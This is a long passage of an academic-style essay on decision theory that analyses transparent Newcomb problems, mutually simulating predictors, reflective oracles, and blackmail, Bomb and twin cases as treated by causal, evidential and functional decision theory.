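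The same distinction applies to the boxes. A predictor facing the contrary agent could leave the box empty and correctly believe that the agent will take only that box, but it would then break the rule that it fills the box whenever it expects one-boxing. The contradiction therefore comes from requiring the predictor to show its belief to the agent, not from assuming that someone could know what a contrary agent will do.

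Ismael also argues that physics does not permit an all-knowing predictor. Even in a deterministic universe, a list of past events fixes a later event only if the list is complete, since something not on the list could always interfere. A predictor inside the universe can collect facts forever without learning that it has them all. Special relativity strengthens the argument because influences that could not yet have reached the predictor, even at the speed of light, may still arrive before the event it is trying to predict.

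This argument limits predictions of physical acts, but it has less force under logical determinism, because a predictor can calculate A(x) from the agent's program A and its input x without knowing the state of the universe. With transparent boxes, though, x includes the predictor's forecast. As Ismael describes it, the predictor then has to predict what it will predict, update on the answer, and change its prediction again.

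Ismael gives an example of the opposite case, in which someone asks a predictor which answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays is correct, just as either forecast is correct for an agent that one-boxes only if the box is full. Published forecasts have milder effects of the same kind. Election predictions, for example, influence who votes.

### Programs that simulate each other

An agent doesn't need to see the forecast if it can calculate it. Scriven's avoider has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and does the opposite. If this were always possible, it would undermine the opaque-box problem too, even though that problem has a fixed point for every policy.

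In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven's argument depends on a hidden premise, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The more the avoider calculates, the more the predictor has to calculate to predict it, and vice versa. For any given avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to finish, and for any given predictor there could be such an avoider, but it does not follow that there could be a pair in which both finish. If only the predictor finishes, the avoider never learns the forecast and the forecast is right. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess.

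If the predictor and the agent each work by running the other's program step by step, they cannot both finish. Let t(P) and t(A) be the number of steps the predictor and the agent take. The predictor has to run the agent's program to the end and then report the result, so t(P) is greater than t(A). The agent has to run the predictor's program to the end and then act, so t(A) is greater than t(P). No finite numbers satisfy both conditions, so neither program halts.

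This reasoning also applies to agents that are not contrary. An agent might simulate the predictor, ignore the result and take one box. A forecast of one-boxing would be correct, but a predictor that simulates this agent never produces that forecast, because the two programs simulate each other endlessly. The agent never acts either, so A(x) has no value for the predictor to match. Even the opaque-box problem is therefore well posed only if the agent's program halts when it faces that predictor.

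A predictor might avoid the loop by proving a theorem about the agent's program instead of running it. This could work for the agent that ignores the result, but not for a contrary agent that successfully calculates the forecast, because no forecast about that agent is correct. An agent with much more computing power than the predictor can also avoid the loop, because it can finish simulating the predictor, though this creates other difficulties.

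Rummens and Cuypers think Lewis and Richardson's emphasis on the amount of calculation misses the main point of the paradox. If the predictor has to announce its forecast at a set time before the act, the avoider can just read the announcement, whichever of them calculates faster. With transparent boxes, the agent likewise learns the forecast by looking, so unlimited computing power would not help the predictor.

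### Banning policies

The most direct solution is to forbid agents from following policies that would falsify the prediction, an approach MacDermott and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Christopher Meacham. This rules out cases where no correct prediction exists. The restriction may seem minor, since it isn't very sensible for an agent to take the $1,000 only when it also gets the million.

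But the ban restricts the agent in an odd way. Suppose the agent sees the million in the second box, and would have taken only that box if it had been empty. The ban then implies that the agent can't take both boxes now, although nothing physically prevents it. So whether an act is available in one situation depends on what the agent would have done in another.

Even with the ban, more than one prediction can be correct. If an agent one-boxes when the box is full and two-boxes when it is empty, either prediction would come true. We could ban that policy too, but only "always one-box" and "always two-box" would remain. The agent would then have to act the same way whatever it saw, which would turn the transparent problem into the opaque one.

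### Predicting a response instead of an act

A less restrictive repair keeps all four policies and changes what the predictor predicts. In the versions given by Gary Drescher and, later, Yudkowsky and Soares, the predictor predicts how the agent would respond to one specified observation. It fills the box if and only if the agent would take one box on seeing it full. In the earlier notation, the forecast is now A(full), a single value that doesn't depend on what the agent actually sees.

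Each policy now has exactly one outcome. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, and an agent that always takes both finds the opaque box empty and gets $1,000. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is full would take one box on seeing the million, so the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. The history in which this agent got $1,000 is no longer possible. An agent that one-boxes only if the box is empty would take both on seeing the million, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing.

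The predictor could equally well have asked about the agent's response to an empty box, or required one-boxing in both cases. These rules also give each policy one outcome, but not always the same one:

| Policy | Fills if agent would one-box on seeing a full box | Fills if agent would one-box on seeing an empty box | Fills if agent would one-box in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
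| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 |

If the predictor considers what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, the contrary policy becomes the best of the four. The agent would take only that box if it were empty, so the predictor fills it, and the agent then takes both boxes. The original story's phrase "fills the box if it expects one-boxing" does not specify which of these problems the agent faces. The repair therefore requires choosing one, and the choice can change which policy is best.

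The repair also gives up accuracy in the ordinary sense. Under Drescher's rule, the contrary agent takes one box and finds it empty, which looks like a mistake by the predictor. But the predictor was right about how the agent would have responded to a full box, which the agent never saw. A record of past games could not confirm this. Someone could check it for a program by running the code on the input "full", but it is much harder to test for a person.

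A fallible predictor creates no new problem under this rule. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about how the agent responds to a full box, an agent who one-boxes only when the box is full has an expected payoff of $990,010. This is $10 more than always one-boxing, because the agent takes the $1,000 in the 1% of games where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty. Always two-boxing has an expected payoff of $11,000.

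FDT's calculation in this problem has a feature that Yudkowsky and Soares call remarkable. An agent that sees the million evaluates two-boxing by imagining a history in which it would probably see an empty box. It reasons that the predictor has certainly considered the procedure the agent is now running, but that the agent's body may not be carrying out that procedure. The agent can give two-boxing a definite value only because it sets aside what it sees.

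### Removing the cycle

MacDermott and colleagues generalize the repair into the principle that predictions should depend on the agent's decision rule and not on its decision. In a problem with a single decision, the decision rule is the policy. They represent decision problems as graphs in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The graph of the original transparent problem contains a cycle. One arrow runs from the prediction to the decision because the agent sees what the predictor did, and another runs back because the prediction is supposed to track the decision.

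A cycle matters because we use these graphs to build a joint probability distribution. We start with the variables that depend on nothing else and follow the arrows, multiplying probabilities. With a cycle there is nowhere to start, and the probabilities we are given may be incompatible. For the contrary agent, no joint distribution satisfies both the predictor's accuracy, which requires that F = T in 99% of cases, and the agent's policy, which requires that F and T always differ.

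Under the principle, one arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction and another from the decision rule to the decision. The arrow from the prediction to the decision stays, and the one going back disappears. If π is the policy, the distribution is

P(F, T | π) = P(F | π) × P(T | F, π).

Whatever probabilities we choose for the two factors on the right, their product is a proper distribution, and each policy has exactly one. Drescher's rule is the special case in which F depends only on the part of π that covers a full box.

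The guarantee is broad because the principle requires so little of the predictor. With four policies, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to decide which ones earn a full box, and all of them produce well-defined problems, including filling the box for everyone and filling it only for contrary agents. None of them makes the contents of the box match the contrary agent's act. The principle makes the dilemma well defined by dropping the requirement that the forecast agree with what the agent does. Someone who thinks that requirement is essential to Newcomb's problem will feel that the principle has replaced the problem with a different one.

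### Random forecasts

The equation F = h(F) may have no solution when F must be 0 or 1, but forecasts can also be probabilities. Suppose the predictor fills the transparent box with probability s. The agent takes one box with probability a if the box is full and b if it is empty, so its overall probability of one-boxing is sa + (1 − s)b. The predictor's probability matches the agent's when

s = sa + (1 − s)b, or s = b ÷ (1 − a + b).

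For the contrary agent, a is 0 and b is 1, so s is one half. The predictor fills the box half the time and the agent takes one box half the time. The formula gives a single answer for every policy except the policy of one-boxing exactly when the box is full. For that policy a is 1 and b is 0, so the formula becomes 0 ÷ 0, and every value of s satisfies the original equation. Randomizing therefore guarantees that a solution exists, but it increases the number of solutions for this policy from two to infinitely many.

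Making the prediction probabilistic also solves less of the problem than it seems to. The statement "this agent will take one box with probability one half" stays true after the agent reacts to the box. But the agent takes both boxes whenever the predictor fills the box and takes one whenever the predictor leaves it empty, so every individual forecast is wrong even though the probabilities are right on average. The agent receives either $1,001,000 or nothing, for an average of $500,500.

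An agent that could see s could defeat even this predictor. It could always take one box when s is at most one half and always take both when s is greater. Its probability of one-boxing would then be 1 or 0, and would never equal s. This works only if the probability jumps at some value of s. If it changed continuously with s, there would always be a fixed point, where s equals the agent's probability of one-boxing.

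In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a way to handle such jumps for programs in general. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that programs can query about each other. Each query tests whether a program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must return yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random. M can query the same oracle, including about its own output.

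The crucial test is a "liar" program that asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to return 1, and then does the opposite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows that neither deterministic answer can be correct. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always returns 0, and if it always answers no, the program always returns 1. The oracle must therefore answer yes exactly half the time. The program then returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random. A program can question the oracle repeatedly to narrow down a probability, but Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that it can never determine the exact value. It therefore can't react to that value the way the agent that could see s did.

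Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a reflective oracle exists. The oracle also avoids the problem of mutual simulation. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to run the other's code, they loop forever. Access to a halting oracle, which reveals whether any ordinary program will stop, does not help, because it can't in general predict programs that consult a halting oracle themselves. With a reflective oracle, each player queries the oracle once about which of its acts has the higher expected payoff, then stops. Both choose heads half the time.

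No ordinary program could replace the oracle, because a deterministic program that correctly predicted the liar would lead to a contradiction. But Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle that is limit-computable. A program can produce estimates that converge on this oracle's answer probabilities, though it cannot determine how close any given estimate is.

Reflective oracles do not guarantee a unique correct prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who use one always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. They also show that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so in a game with several equilibria the oracle determines which one the players reach. The outcome also depends on the oracle in the transparent-box problem. Suppose the predictor fills the box if the oracle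 answers that one-boxing is more likely than not, and the agent takes one box if the box is full and both if it is empty. An oracle is correct if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers yes half the time. The agent gets $1,000,000 in the first case, $1,000 in the second, and an even chance of either in the third.

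## What does it mean to refuse a blackmailer who targets only those who pay?

If a predictor acts on how an agent would respond to one particular observation, every policy can have a definite outcome. A blackmailer who chooses victims by predicting how they would respond to a letter is a predictor of this kind. But philosophers usually ask what an agent should do after receiving the letter, and under some policies no letter arrives.

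### A letter that refusers never receive

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. Publishing it would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that, once started, notifies the agent by letter and publishes the information unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She is a perfect predictor and starts the program if and only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving the letter. The agent receives the letter. Should it pay?

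Until the letter arrives, the problem is consistent and determinate. The blackmailer's decision depends only on A(letter). If A(letter) is "pay", the letter comes and the agent loses $1,000. If A(letter) is "refuse", no letter comes and the agent loses nothing.

The sentence "The agent receives the letter" is true of an agent that pays, but if the agent refuses, it contradicts the rest of the description. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends a refuser the letter, so the refuser's only possible history is one in which no letter arrives. Only agents that are going to pay ever face the question of whether to pay.

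Refusal still means something for an agent that never receives the letter. A(letter) has a value even if the input "letter" never occurs, just as a calculator has a correct output for sums that nobody will ever enter. The blackmailer can find that value by reading or running the agent's program. Refusing a perfect blackmailer is therefore a feature of the agent's policy that the agent never has to act on.

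It is less clear what refusal would have cost an agent that pays. A CDT agent holds the arrival of the letter fixed, so it calculates that refusing would have cost $1,000,000, and it pays. An FDT agent supposes that A(letter) had been "refuse", in which case no letter would have come, so it refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent also pays, since losing $1,000 is better news than losing $1,000,000. But an EDT agent that is certain the blackmailer never errs can infer from the letter that it will pay. Refusal then has probability zero, so its expected value is undefined under the usual definition of conditional probability.

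FDT's calculation is odd in a different way. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that FDT judges refusal entirely by scenarios in which nobody blackmails the agent, so the agent has nothing to refuse. In English, "if the agent were to refuse, it would refuse" is trivially true, so FDT cannot be about what would happen if the agent refused. Schwarz advises FDT's defenders to stop describing it that way and to speak only of what would be the case if FDT's output were "refuse".

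### When the blackmailer can make mistakes

An obvious repair is to let the blackmailer err occasionally. Suppose she is wrong about the agent's response with probability e, whichever response it is. A refuser then receives the letter with probability e and loses $1,000,000 when it comes. A payer receives it with probability 1 − e and loses $1,000. Refusing is the better policy when

1,000,000 × e < 1,000 × (1 − e), or e < 1/1,001.

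| Error rate | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $999.10 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $998.90 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $990 |

Any error rate above zero makes it possible for a refuser to receive the letter, so the description becomes consistent for both kinds of agent. But allowing errors can also change the answer. FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail, it recommends paying once the blackmailer's accuracy falls below about 99.9%, so replacing "perfect" with "99% accurate" to avoid a contradiction reverses FDT's verdict.

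If the damage is D and the demand is d, refusing is better when the error rate e is less than d ÷ (D + d). *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an earlier version of the problem, in which a researcher demands $100 million from a stock-trading AI and threatens it with a virus that would cost it $150 million. With those figures, refusing is better at any error rate below 40%.

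The kind of error matters too, because a refuser can receive the letter only if the blackmailer sometimes mistakes refusers for payers. If she errs only by sparing some payers, a refuser never gets a letter, and the stated situation remains contradictory however often she errs.

The only error Yudkowsky and Soares consider is the blackmailer mistaking a refuser for a payer. They set its probability at 0.0009, so a refuser loses $900 on average, while a payer always loses $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged it. They say the agent would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. This must be a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% a refuser would lose only $110 on average.

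The blackmailer has her own reason to be accurate, since she also loses $1,000,000 if nobody stops the program. She profits only if more than 1,000 out of every 1,001 recipients pay. If payers and refusers are equally common, this happens exactly when e is below 1/1,001, which is also when refusing is the better policy. If nearly everyone pays, she can profit at much higher error rates, and at those rates each potential victim does better on average by being a payer.

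### Termites and four possible worlds

In XOR Blackmail, the letter can reach both payers and refusers. The agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter. The predictor sends the letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house is free of termites and the agent would pay, or the house has termites and the agent would refuse. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or".) The letter explains this rule.

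There are four combinations of letter and termites, and each policy makes two of them impossible:

| World | Agent that would pay | Agent that would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Impossible | Loses $1,000,000 |
| No letter, termites | Loses $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| Letter, no termites | Loses $1,000 | Impossible |
| No letter, no termites | Impossible | Loses nothing |

If the chance of termites is 1%, the average losses are:

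- paying: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

Termites are equally likely under both policies, so paying just adds the payments to the loss. Levinstein and Soares use a formula that would put the payer's loss at $11,000, because it includes the $1,000 payment even when there are termites and no letter arrives, but the ranking of the two policies is the same.

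EDT nevertheless recommends paying once the letter has come, because paying is better news than refusing. If the agent gets the letter and pays, the house is certain to be free of termites, and the agent loses $1,000. If the agent gets the letter and refuses, the house is certain to have them, and the agent loses $1,000,000.

Imagine 1,000 homeowners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse. Ten houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 990 payers without termites and the ten refusers with them. Among the recipients, all the refusers have termites and none of the payers do. But termites are equally common in the two original groups, so the correlation comes entirely from how the predictor chooses recipients.

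This makes XOR Blackmail harder for EDT than many older counterexamples. In a standard defence of EDT, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows its own inclinations learns nothing further from its act, so the misleading correlation disappears. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that self-knowledge does not help here. An EDT agent that already expects to pay still regards refusal as terrible news, so it pays as expected. If it could choose a policy before any letter arrived, it would choose to refuse, because neither policy would then be evidence about termites and paying would only cost money.

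Soares and Fallenstein's original example involves larger sums. An investor faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer demands $100 million. A policy of refusing costs $600,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs $100.2 million.

The example doesn't need a perfect predictor either. In the 2017 exchange that MIRI published, Soares says it works with 99% accuracy, and perhaps even with 51% if termites are expensive enough compared with the payment. Suppose again that 1% of houses have termites. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the chance of termites given the letter is 50% if the agent refuses and about 0.01% if it pays, so an EDT agent still pays. At 51% accuracy, the two chances are about 1.04% and 0.96%. If termites cost $1,000,000, that difference is worth $792, which is less than the $1,000 payment, so the EDT agent would refuse.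 It would pay if termites cost more than about $1.26 million.

### Making bad situations inconsistent

Soares's correspondent in that exchange, an anonymous game theorist, thought that XOR Blackmail with a perfect predictor is self-contradictory. An agent that never pays receives the letter only when its house has termites. But if it pays, the house must be free of termites, since otherwise the predictor would have been wrong. Paying seems to change whether the house has termites. The theorist concluded that the best strategy at the start is never to pay, but that the best strategy for someone who will receive the letter is to pay.

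The theorist wanted to check this by starting before the letter, with a stated probability of termites. With a probability of 1%, there is no contradiction, because each policy has one consistent history with termites and one without. A contradiction arises only if someone fixes the letter and the state of the house and then varies the policy.

Soares agrees that the agent can force a contradiction but denies that this is a reason to pay. Because the predictor is accurate, the agent's policy determines which pair of worlds is possible. The agent has no control over the termites, so a policy of paying the $1,000 only makes the letter come when the house is sound instead of when it is infested.

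Soares replies more generally that a good decision procedure makes bad situations inconsistent. To decide whether to send the letter to the owner of a sound house, the predictor has to consider how the owner would respond. If the owner would refuse, sending the letter would contradict the predictor's rule, so the predictor can't send it. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". Such an owner never gets to refuse in a sound house, because being disposed to refuse keeps the letter away.

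The cosmic-ray example illustrates the same point: an EDT agent takes $1 while a CDT or FDT agent takes $100. Soares concludes that people can control an EDT agent by telling it specific facts about itself. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, nobody has to tell the agent anything. If it believes that it almost always takes the $1, it treats taking the $100 as a sign of brain damage, so it takes the $1, which confirms the belief. The sender of the XOR letter exploits this weakness by arranging a correlation between paying and good news.

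Still, making a bad situation inconsistent helps an agent only if what happens instead is better. An agent that pays in XOR Blackmail can never receive the letter in a house with termites, which is the worst of the four worlds for anyone opening the letter. But its house is just as likely to be infested, and the termites just come without a letter. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, an agent that refuses to pay a perfect predictor loses nothing instead of $1,000.

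### The case for paying

Schwarz thinks that refusing can be absurd. Suppose someone is being blackmailed over an indiscretion that would ruin them if it became public, and a single payment of $1 will keep it secret. They are certain they will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter anyone. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. FDT tells the victim to refuse because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for this victim, who is already being blackmailed.

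Because the blackmailer can err, someone who refuses may really be in this situation, so Schwarz's objection does not depend on an inconsistent story. A commenter on his post replied in 2022 that FDT also recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. This is correct, but Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could still be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay $1. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the blackmailer would have to be wrong in fewer than about one in a million cases. The objection therefore applies to some blackmailers, but to a narrower range than the story suggests.

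Defenders of FDT point out that refusers do better on average. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population, but he would instead compare how agents do in each decision problem they might face, however the problem came about. By that standard, someone holding the letter does far better by paying. He adds that an engineer who wanted an agent to resist blackmail could give it a sense of pride, so that it would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. A CDT agent with those values would refuse, and blackmailers would have the same reason to leave it alone.

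In Schwarz's Procreation example, the agent's existence takes the place of the letter. The agent knows that having children would make its life miserable, but it would rather be miserable than not exist. It has reason to believe that its father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended childlessness, the agent would probably not exist. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having children, and that FDT agents have much worse lives here than CDT agents. But this compares only agents who exist. One commenter objected that the father's choice could not have been the same unless his own existence had also depended on it, which starts a regress. Schwarz replied that the agent needs only some reason to believe that the choices were the same.

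Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) contains a stark example of this kind, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes Left will burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing in either box if she predicted Left. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so no later predictor will learn what it does.

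CDT and EDT recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, even though the agent knows it will burn to death if it takes Left. This is because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and there would be no bomb.

MacAskill says that this violates **Guaranteed Payoffs**, a principle he thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy. Under this principle, a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. MacAskill also responds to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything they learn from observation. He says that an agent can be certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well.

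### Judging the policy before the observation

Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, replies that we should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent observes anything. In Bomb, always taking Right costs $100. Always taking Left kills the agent once in 10²⁴ games, so it is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. Demski thinks seeing the bomb doesn't show that this policy was foolish, just as losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in your favour doesn't show that the bet was foolish.

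Demski also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. In Bomb, the construction determines the probabilities used to judge policies. In Mechanical Blackmail with a perfect predictor, the construction cannot deliver a letter to an agent who would refuse to pay, so there is no refuser with a letter to advise.

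MacAskill objects that judging choices by earlier expectations gives bad advice in ordinary cases. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that, judged by their earlier beliefs, they should still choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Judged by those same earlier beliefs, "choose whichever you turn out to like" does better than "choose avocado whatever happens". Judging policies in advance gives the same advice as using the new information, unless something else depends on how the agent would respond to that information, as the predictor's placing of the bomb does.

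This answers the sandwich objection but not Bomb, because the comparison with gambling is imperfect. A gambler can't withdraw a bet after losing it, whereas nothing physically prevents the agent in front of the bomb from paying $100 and living. Demski can say that an agent disposed to withdraw would have had to pay the $100 in almost every game. MacAskill can agree, because he distinguishes the best kind of agent to be from the right act to perform. On his view, it may be best to be someone who refuses blackmail even though each act of refusal is a mistake. Demski points out that we can also ask which output would be best for the agent's algorithm to return on this input, and that by MacAskill's own method the answer is "Left". They agree about the consequences of each policy but disagree about whether the rational choice is the best act or the best output.

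The correspondent in the MIRI exchange took a position close to MacAskill's, saying that FDT is best beforehand, but that someone who cares only about their own life from now on should use what they have learned and follow CDT.

Judging its policy "before the observation" also does not guarantee that an agent will refuse, because the predictor may have gathered her information even earlier. In a variant that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code, and the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to attack. A CDT agent reasons that rewriting itself won't affect the copy the researcher is studying, so it does not commit to refusing, even though it chooses before any threat arrives. To refuse, it would have to treat its present decision and the copy's as the same decision, and choosing a policy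 in advance does not require it to do so.

### Might the agent be the simulation?

Another defence of refusal is that the agent may not know whether it is real or simulated. If the blackmailer predicts by simulating the agent as it reads the letter, the simulated agent has the same experience as the real one. An agent reading the letter may therefore be in the simulation, where refusing would stop the real letter from being sent. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein similarly described an agent that refuses as acting as if it could not tell a real observation from the blackmailer's prediction.

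When a reader put a version of this argument to Schwarz, he replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Whether he is entitled to be sure depends on how the predictor works. It might prove a theorem about the agent or consult notes on the agent's past behaviour, in which case there is no simulated copy he could be. Defenders could say that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent is itself conscious, but then their decision theory would depend on a strong claim about minds.

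Even if the simulation is conscious, the argument does not show that a causal reasoner should refuse. Suppose a perfect blackmailer runs one simulation of the agent reading the letter. The agent cares only about the real agent's money, thinks it is equally likely to be each existing reader of the letter, and treats the other reader's choice as fixed.

If the agent expects both readers to pay, it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Refusing would save the real agent $1,000 in the first case but lose an extra $999,000 in the second, so the agent should pay. If it expects both to refuse, it must be the simulation, because the real agent never receives a letter. Paying would make the blackmailer send a letter to the real agent, who would refuse and lose $1,000,000, so the agent should refuse. Either expectation leads the agent to act as expected, so the possibility of being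 simulated makes refusal stable without ruling out payment. An agent that treats one decision as settling what both readers do will refuse, but this is FDT's assumption, and it leads to refusal whether or not the simulation is conscious.

The argument also requires the simulated agent to care about what happens to the real one. A commenter on MacAskill's essay considers an agent in Bomb that cares only about itself. If it is the simulation, it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, so the choice makes no difference to it. If it is real, taking Left will kill it. It should therefore take Right. The commenter notes that UDT, FDT's predecessor, cannot represent such an agent, because UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another commenter replied that even this selfish agent would want to commit itself to Left before opening its eyes. But if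 it hasn't done so, its values still favour Right once it sees the bomb.

### What will happen and what would have happened

Blackmail and Bomb differ from the original Newcomb problem in what the predictor has to know. A **straight predictor** forecasts what the agent will actually do, without visibly changing the agent's situation in response. Newcomb's predictor is straight because the opaque box looks the same whether it is full or empty. A **counterfactual predictor** forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. The blackmailer is a counterfactual predictor because she has to know how a refuser would respond to a letter she then does not send. Both terms entered the debate in 2026.

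The note in Bomb shows why the difference matters. A straight predictor simulates the agent's actual situation, so she would have to write the note before running the simulation. But she decides whether to plant the bomb only after seeing the result, so the note could not contain reliable information about the bomb. If the note is informative, she must be a counterfactual predictor. For example, she could simulate an agent who reads that there is a bomb, and then leave the bomb and the note only if that agent takes Right.

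MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. The commenter who raised the case of the selfish agent also points out that the answer changes the problem:

| Policy | Simulation sees no bomb | Simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | Burns once in 10²⁴ games | Burns once in 10²⁴ games |
| Take Left unless it has a bomb | Pays $100 once in 10²⁴ games | Pays $100 in almost every game |
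| Always take Right | Pays $100 in every game | Pays $100 in every game |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the best policy is to take Left unless it contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the real agent finds a bomb only when the predictor has erred, and in that case it takes Right. Judging policies in advance therefore agrees with Guaranteed Payoffs in this version. The two conflict only if the simulated agent sees a bomb, because then a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb causes the predictor to plant one.

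A counterfactual predictor who acts on her forecast resembles an opponent in a game who adjusts to the agent's strategy. In games, the best overall strategy normally does badly in some unlikely positions, which makes the FDT agent's losses less peculiar. But game theorists often require a strategy to remain optimal from every position a player could reach, including those it was meant to avoid. As Demski observes, FDT's recommendation in Bomb is optimal for the game as a whole, while CDT's meets this stricter requirement. Under this requirement, a player cannot credibly threaten to refuse a blackmailer, because once the letter has arrived, paying $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000.

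## How does causal decision theory treat copies and reliable predictors?

A CDT agent that has received a blackmailer's letter treats the letter's arrival as fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change it. The agent treats a copy of itself in the same way. Its own act does not cause the copy's act, so the agent assigns a probability to what the copy will do and holds that probability fixed while comparing its own options.

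### Two identical programs

In the deterministic twin problem, CDT recommends defecting whatever the agent's probability p that its twin cooperates. Written out in full, its two sums are:

- cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p
- defect: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Each sum includes a payoff, 0 or 3, that identical programs can never receive. If p is one half, CDT values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, although every agent that cooperates receives 2 and every agent that defects receives 1.

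The calculated value of defecting becomes accurate once the agent is certain it will defect. It should then also be certain that its twin will defect, so p falls to 0 and the value of defecting is 1, which is what the agent gets. The value of cooperating falls to 0, but this is still the payoff from an impossible outcome, in which the agent cooperates and its twin defects.

Soares and Fallenstein object that CDT considers causal links between the twins but ignores the logical one. They think cooperating is better at the moment of choice, so their objection doesn't depend on the benefits of committing in advance. They also argue that CDT is underspecified. An intervention needs a single variable for the agent's act, but a real agent consists of many transistors or neurons and may be spread across several machines.

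Their objection also applies when the other player is an imperfect predictor instead of an exact copy. They imagine an artificial agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation. With the payoffs above, agents that cooperate average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and agents that defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperators do better whenever the accuracy exceeds 75%, but CDT recommends defecting however accurate the predictions are.

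In a version of the twin case with larger sums, someone copies a deterministic AI system, places the two copies light years apart, and gives them exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one copy writes, the other writes too. Even if they were offered $10 million to write different things, they would write the same thing. The case requires only that the hardware works, because the program is deterministic even if physics is not.

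If one of these agents is 99% sure that its copy will take the $1,000, CDT values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. Yet the agent knows that it will receive $1,000,000 if it cooperates. Critics conclude that CDT compares amounts that the agent has no reason to expect.

Causal theorists can accept this account of how the copies' acts match. On their view, the $10,000 figure measures how good the effects of cooperating would be, given the agent's current opinion about things it cannot affect, including the copy's act. It is not a forecast of what cooperators receive. Whatever the copy does, taking the $1,000 leaves the agent $1,000 richer.

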